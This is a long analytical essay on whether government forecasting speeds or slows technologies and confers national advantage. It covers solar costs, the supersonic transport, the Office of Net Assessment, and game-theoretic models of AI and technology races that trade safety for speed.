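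The programme was only part of the reason the vaccines arrived so quickly. They drew on decades of earlier research, and Moderna began its first trial in March 2020, before the programme existed. Pfizer took no US government money for development. High infection rates in the autumn also produced trial results sooner. The programme probably did more to speed up mass production than the first authorisation.

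Guaranteed markets have also made clean energy cheaper, although forecasters underestimated how fast costs would fall. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none was above 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. A panel that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and about $20 at the actual rate.

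Way and colleagues based their forecasts partly on Wright's law, which holds that each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20, ten doublings reduce the cost to about 11 per cent of its original level. The researchers concluded that switching quickly to clean energy would probably save the world trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels. A finance ministry that believes this has a reason to buy solar panels now, and its purchases add to total production, which helps bring about the forecast fall in cost.

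The case for buying early depends on whether production causes the fall in cost. If panels simply get cheaper over time, a government should wait, so an accurate forecast would delay its purchases. François Lafond and colleagues tested this with American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered equipment because it needed it, not because it was cheap. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. So early orders do bring a technology forward, but by less than a purely causal reading of Wright's law suggests.

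### Reasons to stop

Analysis slows a technology when it shows that the technology will lose money or do harm. Analysis showed both problems with the supersonic airliner that President Kennedy promised in 1963. The following year, the US aviation authority flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, making eight sonic booms a day, and more than a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. Airlines would buy far fewer of the aircraft if they could not fly them over land. In 1969 a panel of presidential advisers led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government stop funding the project. The White House kept the report secret and carried on, but Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress, which ended funding in March 1971.

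The advisers were right about the economics. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, sold very few and never recovered the development costs. It's harder to say how much the analysis contributed to the American decision. Environmental groups had campaigned against the American aircraft, some senators objected to the cost, and the final Senate vote was 51 to 46. With a margin that small, Garwin's testimony could have been decisive, but so could many other things. A ban on civilian supersonic flight over land followed in 1973 and made a revival much less attractive. President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025.

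The dispute strengthened the case for giving Congress its own experts, and in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from genetic testing to nuclear waste. It set out options instead of recommending one, and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it. Its defenders often say that its review of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy new computers saved $368 million. If so, the office stopped a bad purchase, and the government could spend the money on better technology.

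A new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of a drive to cut spending. The commercial internet arrived in the same years and would hide any resulting speed-up in American technology. The Government Accountability Office, another congressional agency, has since taken on some of the work. Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* notes that the House voted $6 million to revive the office in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. The NSF's prediction programme received several times that amount, so Washington has recently been more willing to fund analysis meant to accelerate technology than an office whose reports might have slowed it.

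Regulation based on good analysis can also slow one technology and speed up another. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them down, which gave chemical companies a guaranteed market for substitutes. The Japanese surveys include cases where opposition only held a technology back. Experts had expected a working way to dispose of highly radioactive waste by 2009, and Yokoo lists social rather than technical problems as the reason it had not arrived.

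### Steering before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that affects all attempts to prevent harm from a new technology. When a technology is young, a government can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

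For example, some doctors warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, when few cars used it, but they couldn't prove that small doses of lead were dangerous. Strong evidence of harm to children came half a century later, after engines and refineries around the world had been designed for lead. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

Good forecasts could weaken the dilemma by revealing the harm earlier. But forecasters are least reliable about new technologies many years ahead, when a warning would be most useful. Collingridge, who did not expect prediction to solve the problem, recommended choosing technologies that are easy to change or abandon. For example, a government that finds a fault in a solar panel can buy a different model next year, but it may have spent ten years building a reactor before it finds a fault in the design.

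This advice does not necessarily slow progress. Engineers get many chances to learn from small products that factories make by the million, and solar panels became cheaper much faster than nuclear reactors. The advice also suits the kind of forecasting people do well. An agency that can abandon a technology cheaply does not need to know what that technology will do in twenty years, as long as the agency notices within a few months that something is going wrong.

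### The Fifth Generation alarm

Bad forecasts can speed up technology too. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason, understand speech and translate between languages. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry. The warning was easy to believe because Japan had recently overtaken American companies in memory chips.

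DARPA, the American military's research agency, started the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. Britain began the Alvey Programme the same year, with £350 million from government and industry. Japan spent roughly $400 million on the original project. It produced some interesting research but no computers that could compete with ordinary ones, which were improving faster than its specialised machines. In 1992 Japan offered the project's software free to anyone.

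The United States and Britain spent more than Japan did to counter a threat that never arrived. Their money probably brought forward some work on speech recognition, self-driving vehicles and computers with many processors. But the programmes promised more than AI could then deliver, and the disappointment contributed to funding cuts in the late 1980s. An accurate forecast of the Japanese project would have calmed this technology race by removing one reason for the spending.

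Even with a better forecast, the spending might have gone ahead. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe how DARPA's managers already wanted a large computing programme and used the Japanese project to win support for it. If officials want an alarming forecast because it helps them get money, a more accurate one may go unused, as the American intelligence agencies' prediction market did. Wartime and Cold War weapons decisions include more dangerous examples of the same mistake.

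### How many months?

A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect when a government just chooses projects better. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a government steers 20 per cent of the research in a field, and better selection makes that part 10 per cent more productive. Total progress then rises by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. A technology that was 20 years away now takes 20 / 1.02 = 19.6 years, so it arrives about five months sooner. In general,

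speed-up = T × (1 − 1 / (1 + sg)),

where T is the number of years until the technology would otherwise arrive, s is the share of research that the government steers, and g is the gain in productivity from choosing better.

The answer depends heavily on s. The federal government funds about 18 per cent of American research and development, close to the 20 per cent in the example, and about 40 per cent of basic research. But most civilian technologies depend on research done all over the world. The United States does roughly 30 per cent of that research, so the federal government's share of the world total is only about 5.5 per cent. For a weapon that only one government is developing, that government's share could be 90 per cent or more.

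Another way to estimate s is to measure how much progress public research causes. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens (2023) used sudden changes in American research budgets since the Second World War to attribute about a quarter of business productivity growth to government-funded research. That share would raise the speed-up to about six months. They also estimated annual returns of 150 to 300 per cent on non-military research. If such findings persuade a government to spend 10 per cent more on projects of the same quality, the formula treats this the same as choosing projects 10 per cent better. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no comparable effect on productivity from military research, but business productivity is a poor measure of progress in weapons.

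There is less evidence about g. Li and Agha's results imply that 10 per cent is optimistic. An agency would have to fund projects that score a full standard deviation higher in review, on average, to get 14 or 15 per cent more patents or citations. An improvement a third as large would give about 5 per cent more. Even that estimate assumes the scores predict success among the projects agencies now fund, which Fang and colleagues doubt.

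| Illustrative case | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent of research steered, 10 per cent more productive, 20 years away | 4.7 months |
| Same, but only 5 per cent more productive | 2.4 months |
| Same as the first, but government steers 5.5 per cent of research | 1.3 months |
| Same as the first, but government steers 40 per cent | 9 months |
| Same as the first, but government steers 90 per cent | 20 months |
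| Same as the first, but the technology is 4 years away | 0.9 months |

The formula also assumes that the improvement starts at once and that research is the only source of delay. If safety trials and construction take 8 of the 20 years, better selection shortens only the other 12, and the speed-up falls from 4.7 months to 2.8. If the new forecasts are misleading and make the government's share of research 10 per cent less productive, the technology arrives about five months later than it would have without them.

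Averages like these leave out the decisions with the largest effects. If a technology has to wait for a factory, building the factory two years early can bring the technology forward by two years, even if the government pays for almost none of the research. A warning that leads a legislature to cancel a project can delay the technology by decades. Better analysis probably shifts most technologies by a few months at most, but it could speed up or slow down a few of them by years.

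## Whether foresight gives a country a lasting lead

A country that gets a technology years early becomes more powerful only if it finds a good use for the technology and reorganises around it before its rivals catch up. In 1992 a Pentagon study foresaw that computers and precision weapons would transform war. The United States already led in those weapons and stayed far ahead for about two decades. But the study seems to have changed the American armed forces less than its sponsor wanted, and Chinese officers were reading about the same ideas. Foresight has helped countries that could already act on it, but it has rarely produced a lasting lead by itself.

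### From an early view to an advantage

In the 1930s all the great powers could build tanks, aircraft and radios. Germany combined them in fast-moving armoured divisions and dominated land warfare from 1939 to 1942. Krepinevich (2002), in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, contrasts this with the war at sea, where the United States and Japan both saw the potential of aircraft carriers and acted on it, so neither gained the dominance Germany had on land. A correct forecast gives a country little advantage if its rival has made the same one. Rivals will make the same correct forecasts more often now that AI has made good forecasts easy to produce.

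Germany's advantage didn't last either. By 1943 the Soviet army had learned to fight in a similar way, and Germany's enemies were building far more tanks. The country that goes first also makes serious mistakes that others can watch and avoid.

Many countries never get that far, because they fail to reorganise. The British army introduced the tank and the British navy built the first true aircraft carriers, but other countries worked out how to use them best. Officers who have spent their careers on one way of fighting have reasons to resist another. Krepinevich found that peacetime innovation in the American forces had depended on senior officers who backed a new method and could protect and promote the younger officers who took it up. Defence secretaries rarely forced such changes, because they left office too soon. If so, an accurate forecast may be more useful to senior officers than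 to the defence secretary.

### Inventing a technology and using it

Scholars disagree about which step matters most. The traditional account stresses invention: a country rises by dominating a few new industries before anyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who attributes past dominance to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, rejects this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had studied past industrial revolutions for lessons about competition in AI and repeatedly found evidence against the traditional account.

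Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. As he explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, such a technology matters only once it has spread to its potential users. Suppose a new technology makes any firm that adopts it 20 per cent more productive. If the country that invented it gets it into a tenth of its economy, total output rises by 2 per cent, while a rival that copies it and gets it into half of its economy raises its output by 10 per cent.

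Ding argues that although Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors, and many people expected it to become the leading economic power, according to a review of Ding's book for the IMF (2024). It never overtook the United States, where more industries made good use of computers.

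If Ding's theory is right, a government gains more from learning why its firms are slow to adopt a technology than from predicting the next invention, which weakens the case for racing to be first. But the theory rests mainly on three industrial revolutions, and it applies less well to a weapon that can change the balance of power before it has spread. For example, the United States needed very few atomic bombs in 1945, and no other industry had to adopt them.

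In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads more slowly, and gives the first country to master it a longer lead, if it costs a lot and requires armed forces to reorganise. Carrier warfare was expensive and required reorganisation, so few navies ever managed it. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but fitted fairly easily into existing forces. Suicide bombing was cheap but required a group to change how it recruited and operated. Young groups adopted it, while the Provisional IRA, which had established methods, did not. A foresight office could use a new weapon's cost and the reorganisation it requires to estimate how long a lead in it would last.

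In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that leads in weapons now last longer because weapons have become so complex. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within about three years. China had much more trouble imitating the F-22, an American stealth fighter, even though its hackers had stolen data on American aircraft. The F-22 needs about 1.7 million lines of software, compared with about 1,000 for an American fighter of 1960. Much of the knowledge of how to make the parts of such a complex weapon work together exists only in the heads of experienced engineers, so spies can't steal it.

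Complexity has mostly delayed China rather than stopped it. By 2025 China had built about 300 stealth fighters of its own and had flown two more advanced designs in public. Ding and the Gillis also disagree less than they seem to, because some technologies are much harder to copy than others. Any country can learn the idea of an electric motor from a textbook, so its advantage depends on how widely its firms use motors. Stolen drawings aren't enough to reproduce a stealth fighter, so being able to build one at all is an advantage.

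### Why some countries reorganise

In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), Mark Zachary Taylor asks why countries with similar policies get such different results. Those who lose out from new technology, such as workers whose skills lose value and firms with outdated factories, use politics to block it. Taylor argues that their resistance gives way when people fear foreign enemies or economic dependence more than they fear one another, a condition he calls "creative insecurity". Taiwan and Israel, which both have threatening neighbours, became strong in technology. Creative insecurity would help to explain why the mistaken alarm over Japan's fifth-generation computers led the American and British governments to spend more.

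In *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness* (2022), Michael Mazarr and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, compared societies from ancient Rome to modern Japan and identified seven qualities that recurred in successful ones. Better government forecasting would strengthen at most two of these, effective institutions and a habit of learning and adapting. The others included national ambition, a shared identity and widely available opportunity. The study's evidence is hard to interpret, since a rich and growing country can afford better institutions and finds it easier to offer opportunity.

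Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) suggests that foresight may affect when countries adopt powerful technologies more than whether they do. Military and economic competition eliminates countries that do without such technologies and favors those that adopt them, even by luck. Japan's rulers let firearms decline during more than two centuries of peace, until American warships arrived in 1853 and showed how far behind the country had fallen. Within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Dafoe still allows countries some influence over how technology develops, because competition is weaker at some times than at others, rivals can agree to limits, and there are usually several competitive ways to build the same thing.

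### The Pentagon's forecast of a revolution

The Office of Net Assessment was the American government's main attempt to turn long-range analysis into military advantage. The Pentagon set it up in 1973 to compare American and Soviet strength, and Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. Krepinevich's essay *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (CNAS, 2025) puts the office's staff at about a dozen and its research budget at about $20 million. The office sent its findings straight to senior officials so that nobody else in the Pentagon could soften them.

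In the 1970s Marshall's staff noticed that Soviet officers were writing about a coming revolution in warfare. The officers imagined a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors find a target far behind the front, computers pass on its location, and an accurate missile soon destroys it. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet general staff, said that such weapons could make conventional forces at least ten times as destructive. The United States was building most of the technology, but the Soviets had thought harder about how it would change warfare.

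Krepinevich, then an army officer, joined the office and studied whether the Soviets were right. In an assessment finished in July 1992, he concluded that they were. He defined a military-technical revolution as a combination of new technology, new ways of fighting and new organisations that fundamentally changes how wars are fought. He expected the change to take decades and perhaps to make forces more than ten times as effective.

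The study described the United States as the clear leader but a long-term monopoly as impractical. It recommended that the country aim to dominate a few areas instead of all of them. An advantage based on a single technology would probably not last, because others could buy or copy it. The hardest thing to copy would be the ability to connect many weapons, sensors and trained people into one system. The Gillis later reached a similar conclusion about aircraft.

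The study listed Japan and Germany, or a united Europe, as able to compete fully, and said that France, Russia and China might join them within twenty years. Japan and Germany never tried to compete, but China did, and by about 2010 it had a missile designed to hit moving aircraft carriers. The study was a better guide to the future than the common view in 1992, but it gave no probabilities, so nobody can score its accuracy.

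### How the United States used its early view

The study found little evidence that the American defence establishment was preparing for a revolution, or even considering one. When Marshall circulated Krepinevich's 1992 original, he urged readers to turn to the last four pages, on how the Pentagon could find and encourage useful innovations. Watts (2011), in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, credits the study with starting the long American debate of the 1990s over "transformation", which later spread to NATO. The Pentagon opened an Office of Force Transformation in 2001 and closed it five years later.

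Guided weapons made up a much larger share of American bombing in 2003 than in 1991. About 92 per cent of the more than 230,000 munitions used in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq were unguided. In 2003 American-led forces used fewer than 28,000 munitions, of which about 65 per cent were guided. These figures imply that roughly 18,000 guided weapons were used in each war, while the number of unguided ones fell from over 200,000 to about 10,000.

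Marshall was unimpressed, and compared the American forces with those of the years between the world wars. In 1993 he thought they had reached about 1922, and in 2008 he said they were still "not at 1930". Some participants at a 2009 workshop thought he was badly wrong, and one put the date in the early 1960s. Watts explains that the two sides were measuring different things. The participants were looking at how much more efficient the United States had become at bombing enemies who could not strike back with similar weapons. Marshall wanted to know how it would fight an enemy with thousands of accurate missiles, which the wars against Iraq and the Taliban had not tested.

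The study's influence on the bombing is doubtful. American forces had already used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, and seeing them work in 1991 gave them a clear reason to buy more. The American lead came mostly from investments made during the Cold War, when the Soviet threat was real and budgets were large. That fits Taylor's theory better than the idea that a small office with good foresight created the lead.

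### What Chinese officers learned

Chinese strategists followed the debate closely, reading Ogarkov and studies that Marshall's office had commissioned. General Chen Zhou, the main author of four Chinese defence white papers, said in 2012 that Marshall was among the most important influences on Chinese defence thinking in the 1990s and 2000s, according to Asia Times' *Andrew Marshall the last wise man* (2019). Chen told *The Economist* that he and his colleagues had translated every word Marshall wrote.

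Some Chinese military writers saw American ideas as an opportunity to catch up. In 1998 Wang Baocun, then a senior colonel, called the revolution in military affairs "a chance of a lifetime" in the Chinese army's newspaper. He argued that information technology is harder to keep secret than nuclear or stealth technology, and that civilian industry develops it first, so China could absorb other countries' advances and skip some of the stages they went through. By 2004 the government had an official doctrine for a revolution "with Chinese characteristics".

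China also had an easier task. Krepinevich had warned that many rivals would want only to keep American forces out of their region, which takes much less than controlling it themselves. For example, a country can threaten carriers near its coast without having carriers that can cross the Pacific. RUSI's *US and Chinese Military Transformation Asymmetries* reports that writers in both countries agreed that many armed forces would be able to get the new weapons, and that the real contest would be over organisation and doctrine.

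It is hard to tell how much Marshall's office contributed to this. Chinese officers had watched American precision weapons destroy much of Iraq's army in 1991, and in 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis. Those events would have made Chinese generals think about precision weapons even without the office's studies, which probably helped to explain what the officers had seen. Chinese study of American methods continues. Erickson (2026) presents a translated article in which Chinese air force authors examine more than a dozen American-led conflicts and recommend countermeasures.

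The episode suggests that foresight about war is hard to keep secret. Krepinevich drew on large panels of experts and used almost no classified information, partly because Marshall wanted people to share a vocabulary for discussing the future. A government may need that kind of open discussion to persuade its own forces to change, but its rivals can follow the discussion too.

### The office closes, and partly reopens

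On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment shut. His memo reassigned all the office's staff and cancelled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment* (2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the Pentagon would rebuild the office to match the department's priorities, Bertuca reported in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025).

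Krepinevich argued that closing the Office of Net Assessment was a mistake, since it had recognised China's ambitions in the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to become a cooperative partner. He was not a neutral judge, because he had worked there and the government had paid for some of his later research. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warned that the closure would help China and make miscalculation more likely. The office's critics also had a case, including Senator Charles Grassley, who had complained for years that it paid contractors for papers that had little to do with net assessment.

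The office's influence had always depended on the defence secretary. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) notes that some secretaries, such as Donald Rumsfeld, relied heavily on Marshall, while others did not. An office of a dozen people that answers to one official can quickly lose its readers.

The office's current status is somewhat unclear. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored it at a lower rank, and the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment* adds that it has a smaller budget. But the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026), updated in August, records that Hegseth abolished the office and its director's post, and does not mention a restoration. The most likely explanation is that the list covers only senior positions and the restored office no longer has one.

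### Watching other countries' science

China has put more effort into following foreign science than into American-style net assessment. It founded a national institute for scientific information in 1956 to collect, translate and distribute foreign research. In *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi counted more than 400 major institutes doing this work by 1985. Two Chinese specialists wrote in a 1991 manual that open sources such as journals, patents and conference papers could supply about 80 per cent of the information needed on defence technology.

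Engineers use a system like this to find out what has already worked elsewhere, which is easier than forecasting. It can save a country years of failed experiments, but mostly by helping it follow other countries. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. This gave it access to a large body of existing software, but its own design work declined, and its computers stayed years behind the American ones. China has avoided this outcome in several fields by also spending heavily on original research, so its information system is only part of the reason for its rise.

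Some Americans want a comparable system. In 2020 Hannas, Puglisi and colleagues at Georgetown University proposed a national centre to analyse foreign science from open sources. In 2022 Senators Michael Bennet, Ben Sasse and Mark Warner introduced a bill for an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would combine intelligence with commercial data to judge how the United States compares with its rivals in important technologies. Bennet and Warner introduced another bill for the office in 2023 with Senator Todd Young, but neither bill became law.

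Such an office would mainly compare the country with its rivals, unlike the critical-technology assessments that Fuchs's network tested. These comparisons could slow a race, as a realistic assessment of Japan's fifth-generation project might have done, or start one. In 2005, for example, such an office might have found that China was closing the gap in missiles faster than most officials believed, and called for more spending.

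### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Many people who worry about dangerous technology still want a responsible country to stay ahead. A country needs a comfortable lead to stop and test a system or fix a fault without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about advanced AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He claimed that having a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, could decide whether the leader has time to make its systems safe.

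Others argue that trying to build a lead alarms rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a country that seeks a monopoly on the most powerful AI could provoke others to sabotage its projects.

If one country could finish a dangerous technology in 60 months and its rival in 66, the leader could pause for six months without losing first place.

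| Case | Leader could finish | Rival could finish | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | Month 60 | Month 66 | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up, rival does not react | Month 54 | Month 66 | 12 months |
| Leader speeds up, rival reacts | Month 54 | Month 58 | 4 months |

A leader that uses its whole lead for caution finishes on the same date as its rival, so the rival's date is the effective deadline. If the leader speeds up and the rival does not react, the deadline stays at month 66, and the leader has twelve months instead of six to test a nearly finished system. The extra time helps because engineers can find faults in such a system that they would miss in a plan. If the rival reacts, the deadline comes eight months earlier and the pause for testing is shorter too. The benefit also depends on the leader pausing rather than using its lead to get further ahead.

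The United States had an unusually large lead in the 1990s. Krepinevich wrote in 1992 that the country might have a "window of opportunity" to think carefully about its goals, because it had no hostile rival of comparable strength. It slowed down in some ways. It cut military spending, and it has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992. But the end of the Cold War explains this restraint at least as well as the lead does, and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 even though it was falling behind.

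It is unclear whether the American lead provoked China to spend more. China's military budget grew quickly after the mid-1990s, but so did its economy, and outside analysts estimate that military spending stayed at around 2 per cent of national income. The lead seems to have had more effect on what China bought, including missiles that could reach American ships and bases. These weapons pose a serious threat to American forces, even though the share of income China spends on its military has not risen dramatically.

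During the Cold War, Marshall's office tried to alarm the Soviet Union. Marshall later wrote that Soviet officers had seemed very worried about American precision weapons, so his office concluded that it would be useful to "intensify those concerns" through further investment. Ogarkov did press for more spending on new technology, but he lost his post in 1984, and Mikhail Gorbachev later chose to cut forces and negotiate. A different leader might have listened to Ogarkov. Admirers of the strategy say it helped to exhaust the Soviet Union, while others give more weight to the failures of the Soviet economy and to Gorbachev's beliefs.

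Leads rarely last long. *Strategy for Staying Ahead* (1999), from CSBA, the think tank that Krepinevich directed, warned that American dominance would probably not be an exception. A government that wants time to be cautious would do better to seek a lead that is hard to copy and does not look like preparation for an attack. Training more engineers and helping ordinary firms adopt new technology, as Ding advises, would suit that aim better than a crash programme to build a weapon before rivals do.

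## What game theory says about knowing a rival's strength

A government that learns how strong its rival is may race harder or relax. Formal models of technology races suggest that this knowledge is most dangerous when the two sides are close and a small lead is enough to win. When luck plays a larger part, governments usually take fewer risks if they know each other's strength than if each knows only its own. A government might also forecast whether a technology is feasible, how dangerous it is or what a rival intends, and these forecasts affect racing in different ways.

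### Trading safety for speed

Carl Shulman, whose proposals for better official forecasting prompted Tomasik's doubts, co-wrote the best-known model of a technology race in the same year. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They say the model also fits other races with a large prize for finishing first.

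Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins. Its technology works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

Suppose one team has capability 1.2 and another has 0.9. If both are completely safe, they score 0.2 and −0.1, and the stronger team wins. If the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.6, its score rises to 0.3 and it wins, but with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. That point matters much more when µ is 0.5, because the teams' capabilities can then differ by at most half a point, than when µ is 10.

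A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much less it values a rival's safe win than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

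**Nobody knows any capabilities, even their own.** This is less strange than it sounds, because a team may know its budget without knowing how hard the problem is. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning, instead of letting an equally careful rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. The cut therefore brings a gain of d × se/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs d/n. The gain and the cost balance when

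s = µ / (en).

If µ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A strong team expects to win anyway and can afford to be careful, while a weak one has to gamble. The same balancing of gain and cost gives a team of capability x the safety level

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is x/2. A bidder in a sealed auction faces the same problem, since a higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit. The most capable team always wins, so disasters happen when even the winner is weak. The average risk is

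1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is less than en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

**Everyone knows everyone's capability.** Now only the leader's advantage over the second team matters. Call it Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can draw level by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will not try to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means that the leader can afford

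s = Δ / e,

again up to a maximum of 1. A leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) chooses a safety of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the lead is only 0.05, the risk is 95 per cent. Close rivals cut safety because each knows that a small cut by the other would change who wins. The leader has to keep cutting until overtaking it is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is

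1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) if µ is less than e, and

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

### Bitter enemies and milder rivals

For two bitter enemies with e = 1 and µ = 2, the race becomes more dangerous with each addition to what the teams know. If neither team knows any capabilities, each chooses s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the lead is less than 1 in three-quarters of races, and the risk in those races averages 5/9, so the overall risk is 3/4 × 5/9 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

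Two milder rivals, with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, choose a safety of 1/2 if they know nothing, so the risk is 1/2. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 1/3. Dividing by 1.5 gives an average safety of 2/9 and a risk of 7/9. If capabilities are public, the lead averages 1/6. Dividing by 0.5 gives an average safety of 1/3 and a risk of 2/3, so public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge.

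The difference comes from the lower enmity. With µ still at 0.5 but e = 1, both risks would be 5/6. Halving enmity doubles the safety that a leader can maintain with a given lead, but makes a team that knows only its own capability just a third safer.

The formulas give these risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
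| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

When skill matters a great deal (µ = 10), public knowledge is about seven times as dangerous as private knowledge for two teams. Under private knowledge, the winner takes a serious risk only if both teams are weak, whereas under public knowledge they only need to be close in skill. Adding three more teams widens the difference in danger, because the best two of five teams are often close in skill but the best is rarely weak.

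Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. They suggest that teams keep their knowledge private when enmity or the importance of skill is high, and share more when both are low. They also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their safest case requires complete ignorance, which is not really possible for a government that already has a research programme and some idea of how well it is doing. For such a government, the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge, and the result depends on the assumption that the strongest competitor always wins.

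### When luck matters

Research seldom rewards the best laboratory every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but let the weaker side win by luck. They consider two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

P = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

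The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the slightest lead becomes enough to win, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

The effect of luck is easiest to see when two states are exactly equal and know it. A small cut in safety, d, raises a state's chance of winning by dm/4, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se. The cut also lowers the state's expected payoff by d/2, because it wins half the time. The gain and loss balance when safety, s, is 2/(em). With enmity, e, at 0.9, equal rivals are completely safe when m is below about 2.2. Their risk of disaster is 63 per cent at m = 6 and 89 per cent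 at m = 20.

Telling two states how strong they are can therefore have opposite effects: they may learn that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and start cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity = 0.9, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more risky when it is above 6. As luck plays a larger part, rivals who know they are close quickly become more careful, because cutting corners gains them little. A state that knows only its own strength becomes careful more slowly, because it can't tell whether the race is close.

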